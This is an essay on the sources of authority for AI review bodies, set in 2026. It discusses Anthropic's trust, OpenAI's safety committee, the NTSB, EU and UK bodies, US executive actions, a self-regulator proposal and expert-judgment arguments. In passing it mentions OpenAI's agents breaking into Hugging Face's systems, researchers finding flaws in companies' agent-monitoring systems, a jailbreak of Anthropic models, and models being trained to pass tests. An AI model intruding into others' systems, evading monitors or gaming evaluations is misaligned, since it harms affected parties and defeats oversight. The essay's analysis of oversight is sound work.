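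*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. Part of the objection is that the public couldn't see what share of the votes would be enough to overrule the trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later used the charter, obtained from the State of Delaware, to report the voting thresholds for changing the trust's stock, but suggested that the earlier concerns all survived in some form.

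By October 2026 the charter had changed. loops found nothing in it that would let other stockholders override the trust. It allowed the trust's stock to be converted into ordinary shares only with the consent of both the trust and a supermajority of several classes. loops inferred that any way of dissolving the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. The charter also referred to an unpublished voting agreement, which might restrict the trust's choice of directors. loops thought Anthropic might publish both documents as part of the share sale. It is unclear whether the company has done so, and coverage of the filings focuses on the share classes.

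The share sale changed who could plausibly override the trust. Public investors can't outvote the founders on a general vote, even if they all agree. On Mowshowitz's reading of the registration statement, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The main concern is now the people who run the company and work for it, rather than outside investors who want higher profits. This is awkward under Majone's second logic, because the trust exists partly to keep the founders to their promise, and the founders hold much of the power to release themselves from it.

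Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so Dario Amodei would need the votes of at least three of the other six, and then the employees' support. Getting both is much harder than dissolving an advisory council. The employees' role is also less strange than it may seem, because OpenAI's staff defeated their board in November 2023 by threatening to leave, and Anthropic's staff could presumably do the same whatever the charter allowed. A formal vote would at least require employees to take a position on the trust itself.

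The founders' special share begins to expire once two or fewer of them, or their successors, remain in Founder LLC. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders have left. The filing, as quoted by The Standard, also provides for the trust's stock to disappear, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose, but the independent body that now chooses most of the directors would be gone.

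The listing arguably strengthens the trust's claim against shareholders. Anyone who bought Class A stock could read beforehand that a trust would choose most of the board, and that the company might give up profitable opportunities for its public purpose. A shareholder who later complains that the trust's directors delayed a lucrative model has a weak case because they bought the shares on those terms. This argument does not apply to people who never bought shares, since they did not accept the terms.

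### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee can block a release itself, whereas Anthropic's trust can only choose directors who might block one. The delegation is also unusual because the committee's power came from OpenAI's nonprofit parent rather than from the company's management.

The grant is harder to withdraw because OpenAI also made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had to decide whether to oppose its restructuring in October 2025. The Delaware terms confirm the committee's power over releases. They also keep its chair off the business's board but let the chair attend that board's meetings and see the information its directors receive. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of stockholders. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general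 advance notice of significant changes to its governance. California's attorney general obtained similar commitments.

A promise to a state official binds a company more firmly than a policy on its website, because the official can usually waive the promise but the company can't. To abolish the committee's power over releases, OpenAI's executives would need to deal with two officials who don't work for them or own shares in the company, whereas Google needed nobody's permission to dissolve its council.

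The terms could still change. A critic told Fortune in June 2026 that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement should its structure make it hard to sell shares at a good price. He was speculating about a future request, but the promise would come under most pressure when keeping it became expensive. The nonprofit might also weaken the committee without changing its formal powers, by appointing members who are unlikely to use them.

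There seems to be no public record of the committee ordering any of OpenAI's pauses in training in 2026, or taking part in the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Management may have acted before the committee needed to, so these decisions can't show that the committee is an effective trustee. The pauses are especially weak evidence, since the committee's explicit power doesn't extend to training. Better evidence would be a case in which management wanted to release a model, the committee refused, and management complied.

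### A failing grade for voluntary commitments

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that AI companies' voluntary commitments don't meet the requirements for legitimate authority. Rost grades six arrangements that are used to govern AI or have been proposed as models for doing so as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six criteria from political theory: legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility (whether someone outside can correct or halt the system), non-domination (whether affected people can contest decisions), subsidiarity (whether decisions happen at the right level) and resilience. The voluntary commitments fail on four of the six criteria, the worst result in the sample.

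To assess an arrangement's legitimacy, Rost asks whether its decisions come with public justifications that the people subject to those decisions could reasonably accept. An arrangement is "failing" if it doesn't meet the core requirements and has no working mechanism for meeting them. Rost argues that companies write the commitments, decide which risks count, choose the tests and interpret the results, all without democratic authorisation. The commitments include those companies made at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul, and the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

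The "failing" grade is harsher than the stated criterion requires. Companies publish some reasons for their decisions, and under Rost's scale an arrangement that partly meets a requirement should count as strained. Much of the case for "failing" concerns who wrote the commitments, not whether the reasons are acceptable. Rost also grades the UK's AI Security Institute as strained, even though a minister created it without legislation. Rost assigned the grades alone and acknowledges that another analyst could reasonably disagree on borderline cases. The sample is also not enough to tell whether these arrangements do badly because the AI systems are so capable or because companies designed weak institutions.

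Rost doesn't discuss Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's committee when assessing the commitments. Including them would make the accountability grade harder to defend. Rost writes that no body can impose consequences on a company for its safety decisions, but Anthropic's trust can remove directors and OpenAI's committee can block a release. Including them would help less with legitimacy, because a company that gives its decisions to a trust no longer judges itself directly but has still helped choose who judges it and write the rules. Neither body has a known duty to explain its decisions to the public.

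"Failing" is too harsh a grade for the board's authority over the company's own directors and staff, who can have good reason to follow a board that their company empowered. It is about right for authority over people outside the company, because they had no part in granting that authority and a published policy doesn't give them one.

Another of Rost's cases shows that consent from the party under review can confer more legitimacy than this. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities in states that have agreed to inspection by treaty, and Rost grades its legitimacy as adequate. A state can at least claim to speak for the people who would suffer if inspections failed, which an AI company can't. A state can still withdraw the agency's authority by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as North Korea did in 2003, but it has to give public notice 90 days ahead.

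## Authority delegated by the state

A company can't give a review board authority over people outside the company, but a state may be able to. Legislatures already decide how much danger airlines, chemical plants and drug companies may impose on everyone else. If a legislature gives part of that decision to a review board, the board's judgment can bind an AI company that never wanted a board. The judgment would also have some authority for outsiders, such as a hospital whose computers criminals might attack with the help of a new model.

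### The argument from public authority

The argument resembles the one for company delegation:

1. Lawmakers answer to the public, so they may set binding limits on the risks that people impose on each other.
2. They can't judge every case themselves, so they may assign part of the work to a specialised body.
3. Within the terms of that assignment, the body's decisions carry the public's authority.

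Lawmakers' authority usually rests on elections, so any weakness in those elections also weakens the authority lawmakers delegate to an oversight board. Legislatures routinely delegate oversight, since none of them tests drugs or inspects aircraft itself.

Most of the difficulty in delegating authority lies in making the terms specific enough. If a legislature told an agency only to "keep AI safe", officials would have to decide what counts as safe, which risks are worth taking and who should bear them. Lawmakers are supposed to make those choices because they answer to the public. Since 1928 the US Supreme Court has required Congress to give agencies an "intelligible principle" to follow, though it has accepted some very vague ones.

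A body that inherits public authority therefore has to meet some conditions:

- Published criteria let companies work out what they must do, and let lawmakers check that officials are applying the policy they voted for.
- Limits on subject, remedies and time stop officials from using a mandate on cyber risk to settle a political quarrel.
- Written reasons show whether a decision rests on the criteria or on something else.
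- Review by a court or another authority gives someone the chance to overturn a decision that falls outside the mandate.

These conditions matter more as a body's power grows, because ordering a company to withdraw its product can harm it more than embarrassing it with a bad test report.

### A board that can only recommend

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It works out their probable causes and recommends changes. By law its investigators can demand evidence, but the agency can't order anyone to adopt a recommendation, as it tells recipients in *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*.

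Congress created the NTSB inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and separated it in 1974, because the department's rules and operations might contribute to an accident. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the president nominates its five members for five-year terms and the Senate confirms them. In June 2025, the NTSB blamed the loss of a door plug from an Alaska Airlines jet on Boeing's poor training and oversight of its factory staff, and said that ineffective enforcement by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had contributed. The FAA is part of the Department of Transportation, so if the NTSB had stayed there, its investigators would have been criticising their colleagues.

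The NTSB can make the transport secretary respond to its recommendations but not adopt them. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the secretary must reply in writing to each recommendation within 90 days, stating whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it. The reply must include a timetable for anything the department plans to adopt and detailed reasons for anything it refuses. The NTSB must put every recommendation and reply in a free public database. Each year the secretary must also report to Congress on the NTSB's recommendations about airlines, listing refusals and explaining missed deadlines. This is a statutory comply-or-explain rule. In Hohfeld's terms, the NTSB has a claim to a reasoned reply but no power over the decision. The duty falls only on the secretary, so the NTSB can only ask a company such as Boeing to respond.

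The NTSB cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations, but recipients have carried out the recommended action in 82% of the more than 13,000 it has closed. In 2025 it closed 113 as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable. These figures leave out recommendations that are still open. At the end of 2025, those included 197 to the transport department's agencies and the Coast Guard on which the NTSB considered the response unacceptable. A refusal lowers the success rate only when the NTSB gives up on the recommendation and closes it, as it did in 2025 after the FAA declined to put all air tours under one set of standards.

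Journalists who looked at particular regulators found worse results. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* reports that nearly a quarter of the recommendations made to the FAA over 25 years were either closed as unacceptable or replaced by a new recommendation after another crash. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) describes a similar analysis, which found that the federal rail regulator had acted on only five of 81 recommendations.

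Even if recipients accepted every recommendation, that would be weak evidence of a board's influence. The board may recommend only changes it expects them to accept. The NTSB's staff aim for recommendations that are "actionable, effective, and measurable", which is sensible but probably excludes some ambitious ideas. Some recipients would also have made the changes anyway. Cases in which a recipient first resisted a recommendation and then accepted it would be better evidence.

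The NTSB's work on the midair collision that killed 67 people near Washington in January 2025 shows how much the effect of its recommendations depends on who receives them. In March 2025, it issued two urgent recommendations about helicopter routes near the airport, and the transport secretary acted on them immediately. It issued 50 more when it finished the investigation in January 2026. Six months later, with the NTSB's mandate and expertise unchanged, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained that "we are no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps" (Homendy 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy*) and pressed Congress to act (WTOP 2026, *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress*).

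A similar duty to reply could work for an AI review board, but the deadline would have to be shorter, because the ninety days that are reasonable for a change to aviation rules are too long when a company plans to release a model next week.

### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act (2024) also separates those who find a problem from those who can act on it, and it lets both groups act before an accident. Article 68 provides for a scientific panel of experts independent of AI developers. Under Article 90, the panel can send a *qualified alert* to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. It can do so if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk. An alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

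The Commission holds the enforcement powers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act, these powers apply from 2 August 2026. If the panel needs information from a company, it has to ask the Commission to request it.

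This arrangement limits scientists to scientific questions. The panel judges whether there is reason to suspect a serious risk, while the Commission decides what risks Europeans should have to accept and defends that decision in court if the developer sues. The arrangement also fits the rule from the 1958 *Meroni* case, in which the European Court of Justice held that an EU institution could delegate clearly defined executive powers to outside bodies, but not wide discretion over policy.

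The panel is weaker than the NTSB in one respect. Under Article 90 the Commission may, but need not, use its powers after an alert, and the Act sets no deadline for a public reply. The Commission could therefore leave an alert unanswered without having to explain why. It also selects the panel's members, so it chooses the people who might embarrass it with an unwelcome alert.

### The UK institute's access to models

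The UK's AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, but it has no legal right to examine a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it can't compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. The companies had usually let it test new models before release.

In September 2026, the institute learned that its access to new models also depended on the goodwill of the US government. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of partners but not to the institute. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic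 not to share their newest models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, a senior official said the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners received them. If a model can find unknown flaws in software, it makes some sense for a government to fix its own software before more people get the model. That argument supports a delay, but it would not support permanently excluding a close ally's testers.

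The restriction didn't last long. On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as reversing the requirement for White House approval. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

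By December, the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on its hardest simulated cyberattack. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that staff had spent five months building the test and that GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in just over five hours without human help. The result shows why a government would want the institute to see models early, although it doesn't show that a customer could carry out the same attack on a real company, because the simulated network had no human defenders and the institute ran the models without their usual safeguards.

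British ministers gave the institute its task, but they can't delegate a right of access that Parliament hasn't created. Parliament could create one for models sold in the UK, much as regulators demand test data before a drug goes on sale. A developer could respond by keeping its model out of the British market, and the law wouldn't stop a model from attacking British systems from abroad. The authority a state delegates is strongest over people and products within its borders, but a frontier model can easily cause harm across those borders.

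### The order that took Anthropic's models offline

The institute has published findings but has had no power to act on them, whereas the US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 without publishing findings. On 12 June, the department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, after 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

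A security flaw reportedly prompted the order. Amazon's researchers had apparently found a way to "jailbreak" the models, or get past the safeguards that stop them from helping with dangerous requests. Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary, and the order followed within about a day. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

The case for acting fast is reasonable. If anyone in the world could use a model to attack hospitals or banks, waiting a month for a full investigation might be reckless. Publishing the details of the flaw would also help attackers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, has severely criticized how the government handled the matter, but he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the government's basic security concerns were legitimate.

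The order did badly on all four conditions for inherited authority. Anthropic had no published criterion for judging in advance which flaws would make a model too dangerous for foreigners. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so the company couldn't easily contest the evidence or fix the problem. Rasser adds that it is unclear whether anyone outside Amazon checked the claim. Amazon is both a competitor of Anthropic in AI and one of its large investors.

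The remedy was also far broader than the stated worry. A patch, closer monitoring or restrictions on certain uses might have been enough, but the government had no graduated set of remedies. It used export-control law, which Congress wrote mainly for things that leave the country. Whether that law covers a foreigner who types a question into a model on an American server is unsettled. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorised the order. If Legion is right, the delegation argument fails because lawmakers never assigned this decision to the Commerce Department.

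The government was also in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it tried to limit how the military used its models. Rasser says some people would call the June order retaliation, but doesn't rely on that theory. With a written finding and an independent check, outsiders could have told whether the order was a security measure or retaliation.

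Anthropic obeyed anyway, presumably because defying the US government would have done it serious harm. The Commerce Department's order worked within hours, but this is evidence of the department's power to harm those who disobey rather than of its authority. The same officials with the same evidence would have had a much stronger claim to authority under a statute that defined an emergency, limited the order to a few days and required a written finding. Rasser proposes a similar process, with a 72-hour emergency review, a temporary order, and a full written decision within 30 days, after which the order would lapse if the government had not justified it. He argues that Congress should create both a body to test models and the legal power to act on its findings, since either would work badly without the other.

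### A review framework that the government keeps secret

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It directed a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaims any licensing scheme. In August the White House said it would keep the framework secret, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026).

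De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses, before it goes on sale. She proposes five questions that a developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer about the process. Most of them had no good public answer in August 2026:

| Question | What the public could find out |
|---|---|
| Which models does the review cover? | The thresholds and tests are classified |
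| How long can it last? | Up to 30 days, but not when the clock starts, what justifies an extension or what happens at the end |
| Who gets access to a restricted model? | Roughly 100 organisations, chosen by unpublished criteria |
| How can a developer contest a decision? | No published procedure |
| What will the public learn? | No duty to disclose how the government assesses models |

Secrecy about some of this is defensible, because developers could train a model to pass a test they had seen, and an adversary could learn which weaknesses American officials worry about. But the government can keep its tests secret and still publish the criteria that trigger a review, so that companies know when a model needs one. De Mooy notes that export-control rules have worked this way for decades, with figures such as encryption key length made public while the methods of assessment stay classified.

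Ball argued that the order, though described as voluntary, had created a licensing system in practice, since OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies at the government's request. He thought nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a company had to do to get approval, so officials would refuse every request. His employer had an obvious commercial interest in faster releases, but officials with no agreed standard do have reason to refuse, because they may be blamed for a bad release and are unlikely to be blamed for a delay.

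If companies cooperate only because refusing would be worse for them, the review has much the same weakness as the June order. If they cooperate because they think the security agencies know things they don't, the review has some authority based on expertise. Either way, Congress hasn't given the group a mandate to approve or forbid releases, so it can't claim delegated authority to do so.

### The White House Accord

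On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including their ability to assist with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.
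2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports of the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The scheme resembles financial auditing, in which managers run the controls but others also judge them. It also gives a board committee a reason to ask questions, since a director who receives a bad audit report will find it harder to claim ignorance later.

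The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It creates no penalties and puts no agency in charge. It doesn't define what makes an auditor independent, so a company can choose and pay its own, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the results. It also doesn't specify what the committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem. A committee could therefore read a damning report, ask for a few improvements and approve the release without breaking the agreement.

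The Accord is a set of company promises, and a president's signature doesn't give it public authority. Congress had no part in it, and the companies can presumably leave when they like. The committees it describes would get their power from the companies' own rules, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust do. OpenAI's commitments to Delaware's attorney general have firmer state backing, since the company can't change them alone. The Accord suggests that lawmakers might later turn its steps into law, which could give the auditors and committees a mandate that the companies couldn't withdraw.

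### State laws and private auditors

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage serious risks. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain that companies design their own safeguards under this approach, while government bodies have the power to verify what the companies claim. They report that this approach has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, but conclude that California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity. One co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is an Anthropic trustee.

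Private auditors could supply some of that capacity, and several bills would give them a legal role. As first introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have given developers a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, took the lighter approach of requiring auditors to enrol with a state agency and letting people report auditors' misconduct to it. Illinois's SB 315 also concerns private auditors. Such bills change a good deal in the legislature, so anyone relying on these three should check their current wording and status.

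Of the two California designs, AB 1405's delegates less. An auditor would still give a professional opinion, and the state would only check who may offer one. SB 813's original approach would have gone much further, because a private certificate could have changed what an injured person could win in court. The hospital in the earlier example never hired the certifier, which might depend on fees from the developer that harmed the hospital. A legislature can change liability law, but it would need to publish the standard that certifiers apply and let courts question a certificate that was issued carelessly.

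### A self-regulator for AI

A more ambitious proposal would create a private regulator for the whole industry, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit, funded by its members, that regulates American stockbrokers. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals.

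Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body for frontier AI along these lines on 14 July 2026. Bloomberg then reported that the Treasury secretary was helping to review a version of it. Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) discussed the idea on *Lawfare Daily* in August, when its prospects were still uncertain. Its practical appeal is that an industry body could write rules faster than Congress and draw on engineers who know the systems, while a public agency kept some oversight.

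The main objection is that a private body would exercise public power over people who don't control it. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court considered an extreme case, in which Congress had let the larger coal producers, together with miners' representatives, set wages and hours for the whole industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave some businesses power over their competitors. In AI, a body funded by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could set requirements that those companies already meet and a smaller developer can't afford to meet.

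In 1940, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a scheme in which private coal boards proposed prices and a public commission approved them. This is roughly the legal basis for FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. The limits are still in dispute. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage before the SEC could review the decision. So an AI self-regulator could draw up standards and do most of the testing, but a public agency would need the power to reject its rules and reverse its decisions.

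The agency would also have to understand those decisions. It would most likely be part of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing office, which has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024, according to Rasser. An office of that size might approve whatever the industry's experts sent it, and then there would be little of the public supervision that makes the delegation lawful. More money would help, as would the right to hire people at close to industry pay.

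Elham Tabassi, a former AI adviser at the US standards agency NIST, said in the *Lawfare Daily* discussion that scientists had more or less settled how to run a trial by the time Congress created a regulator for medicines, whereas an AI regulator would have to invent its measurements while using them to make decisions. Companies would then train their models to pass the tests, and the public would assume that a model that passed was safe. This weakens a public agency's claim to authority as much as a private one's, because a legislature's authorisation doesn't ensure that a standard measures what it is supposed to.

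Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations doubted that a body designed by the US government and the leading companies would have political legitimacy at home or abroad. Giving other interest groups seats on its board would address part of the domestic objection, but foreign governments would still have reason to hesitate. In June 2026, their citizens lost access to Anthropic's models because of an American order in which they had no say. An American self-regulator could also cut off their access, even if it followed better rules.

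## Authority based on merit

A legislature can give a review board a mandate, but it can't make the board's members good at judging AI risk. Some people think good judgment is itself a source of authority, whoever appointed the board. The argument runs like this:

1. Some people judge the risks of AI systems better than the executives who decide on releases.
2. Others can find out who these people are.
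3. Companies would make better decisions if they followed them.
4. So companies should follow them.

The argument that merit confers authority would help outside evaluators most. Nobody elected them and few laws give them a mandate, so expertise is usually their best claim to authority.

### Identifying people with better judgment

Outsiders can most easily show that they have better judgment when the task is finding faults. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reported in March 2026 that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar result at OpenAI, where a METR employee worked with one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. In both cases, the outsiders found flaws that the company's own engineers had missed.

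Testers usually know whether an attack worked. Deciding on a release also means predicting what a model will do when millions of people use it, and skill at such predictions is harder to establish. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that people acquire reliable intuitions only in fairly regular environments where they can learn from their mistakes. Chess players and nurses often work in such environments. Someone who estimates the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe gets almost no feedback. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and found that simple statistical extrapolations did better.

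The second premise is also doubtful for forecasts. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested in 2001 that people who can't check an expert's conclusions can still look at credentials, track record, financial interests and what other experts think. On AI risk, these criteria can favor different people. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on short-term questions, put it at 0.38%. The specialists knew more about AI, but the superforecasters had better track records. A government that wanted the best judges of AI risk would have had a reason to appoint either group, and the resulting boards would have had very different estimates of the risk.

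The third premise requires more than knowledge. An expert on biological weapons may be excellent at spotting a dangerous capability but give too little thought to the vaccine researchers who would lose a useful tool. Executives also know things the expert doesn't, such as how much a two-week delay would cost. On Raz's normal justification thesis, a specialist board could therefore have authority over questions in its field but not over the release as a whole.

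### Brennan and Bell on competent rule

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan defends a competence principle. Roughly, a decision that takes away people's life, liberty or property, or seriously damages their prospects, is presumed unjust if an incompetent body made it, or if any body made it incompetently or in bad faith. Brennan starts from criminal trials. If a jury convicts a defendant without looking at the evidence, or because the jurors dislike the defendant's religion, the defendant has a complaint even if the verdict is correct. Brennan thinks people have the same complaint against an ignorant electorate, and that this could justify giving more political power to citizens who know more.

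Brennan wrote the principle for political power, but it also applies fairly well to AI companies. If executives release a model without understanding test results that show it can break into hospital computers, the hospital has grounds for complaint even before anyone attacks it. But the principle only disqualifies incompetent decision-makers, and does not establish who should decide instead.

The principle can also disqualify a board of very capable people if they don't have enough time to make a decision competently. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated. They initially had two days on site and ended up with six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, and they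 warned that the agents' judgment was significantly worse than a human researcher's.

The political theorist Daniel Bell argues for rule by the most able in *The China Model* (2015). He says that most voters know too little about policy, and that elections leave out foreigners and future generations, whom a large country's decisions also affect. In his preferred system, people elect their local governments, but the state selects its top leaders for intellectual ability, social skills and virtue. Candidates prove themselves over decades by running a county and then a province. An AI review board could copy this by giving evaluators small tasks with checkable answers before trusting them with a release.

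Bell draws on how China promotes its officials, but treats meritocracy as an ideal that China often fails to meet. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu (2012) found no evidence that the Communist Party promoted officials for strong economic growth, but ties to senior leaders did help. Bell also concedes that leaders chosen for merit may abuse their power, become a closed elite, and find it hard to justify their position to people outside it.

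### Estlund's objection

The American philosopher David Estlund thinks the merit argument goes wrong at its last step. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he grants that some people may know better than others how to govern, and even that others may know who those people are, but he denies that this gives them a right to rule. He calls the mistaken inference the expert/boss fallacy and replies to the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, a nutritionist may know what you should eat but has no right to throw out your food.

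Estlund also requires any claim to authority to have a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. He uses "qualified" to exclude views that are crazy or vicious, so a racist's objection to a competent judge doesn't count. But some qualified people could still reasonably doubt any particular group's claim to be wiser than everyone else. Even if educated people know more about politics, they may share a bias that does more harm than their knowledge does good. Someone can reasonably suspect this without being able to name the bias.

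AI evaluators face a similar suspicion. Many of them know each other, have worked for the companies they evaluate, and broadly agree on which dangers matter. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Even if Sacks is wrong about METR, people could reasonably doubt that members of one small professional circle should decide for everyone else.

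Estlund's requirement may be too strict. People who seem reasonable reject almost every claim to authority, including those of elected governments, so the requirement's strictness depends heavily on how he decides who is qualified. But his objection to authority based on merit holds without the whole theory, as the example of a competitor's better-informed safety team showed. Merit works better as a reason to appoint someone, whose authority then comes from the appointment.

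Brennan avoids the fallacy because he claims only that incompetent people shouldn't rule, which leaves open who should.

The objection is much weaker when a board only reports findings, because the board doesn't claim the right to give orders. METR can tell the public about a gap in Anthropic's monitoring without asking anyone to obey, though it has to be reliable and people need some way to tell that it is. The objection applies again if findings have automatic consequences. Suppose a company promises to cancel any release that its evaluators rate as high-risk. The evaluators then determine which releases the company must cancel when they decide how much risk counts as high, and outsiders can fairly ask who gave them that power.

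### Condorcet's jury theorem

Boards usually have several members, which can make them more reliable than any one expert. The French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet showed how in his 1785 jury theorem, which applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If every member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than any single member. Its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

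Suppose a board of seven must decide whether a model is safe to release, and each member is right 70% of the time. The chance that exactly four members are right is 22.7%, compared with 31.8% for five, 24.7% for six and 8.2% for all seven. Any of these gives a correct majority, so the board is right about 87% of the time.

Now suppose that in 30% of cases all seven members rely on the same evidence from the company and reach the same judgment. In those cases the board is right 70% of the time, the same as a single member. Its overall accuracy is then 0.7 × 87.4% + 0.3 × 70%, or about 82%.

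Adding members only partly solves this problem. A board of 21 would be right about 97% of the time if its members were independent, but only about 89% of the time if they shared evidence as often as the board of seven. No board that shares evidence this often can exceed 91%, however large. Giving the original seven members separate evidence would achieve nearly as much as tripling the board's size.

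Misleading evidence is worse. If the company leaves out its most worrying test results, so that the shared judgment is right only 40% of the time, the accuracy of the board of seven falls to about 73%, barely better than one member working alone. If each member were right only 40% of the time on every question, a majority of seven independent members would be right just 29% of the time, and the board would do better to let one member decide.

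These percentages are made up, since nobody has measured how often AI review boards are right. Independence in Condorcet's sense is also different from financial independence. Seven retired professors with no shares in any AI company will all make the same mistake if they trust the same misleading chart.

### How often the FDA follows its experts

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines can go on sale, often consults committees of outside experts. The experts vote in public, but the FDA doesn't have to follow their votes. Researchers can therefore count how often the agency agrees with experts who have no power over it.

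Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) studied 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 at which FDA advisory committees voted. The FDA disagreed with 22% of the committees' recommendations, and in about three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee. Daval and colleagues (2023) studied drug committees from 2010 to 2021 and found that the FDA's decisions matched 88% of 298 votes. The FDA approved new drugs 97% of the time when committees supported them, but withheld approval only 67% of the time when committees opposed them.

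Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was stricter than its advisory committees, while Daval and colleagues found that it was more likely to override a "no" than a "yes". The samples covered different years and decisions, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Delay may also matter. If the FDA rejects a drug after a positive vote and approves it two years later, a researcher could count that as either agreement or disagreement.

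High rates of agreement probably overstate the committees' influence, since the FDA's staff and the committee study the same trials and would often agree anyway. Negative votes are a better test of influence. The FDA approved about a third of the new drugs that committees opposed, though some of those approvals may have come after better data became available. The FDA doesn't sell the drugs it approves, whereas an AI company decides whether to release its own product, so an advisory board that opposes a release will probably get less deference than an FDA committee does.

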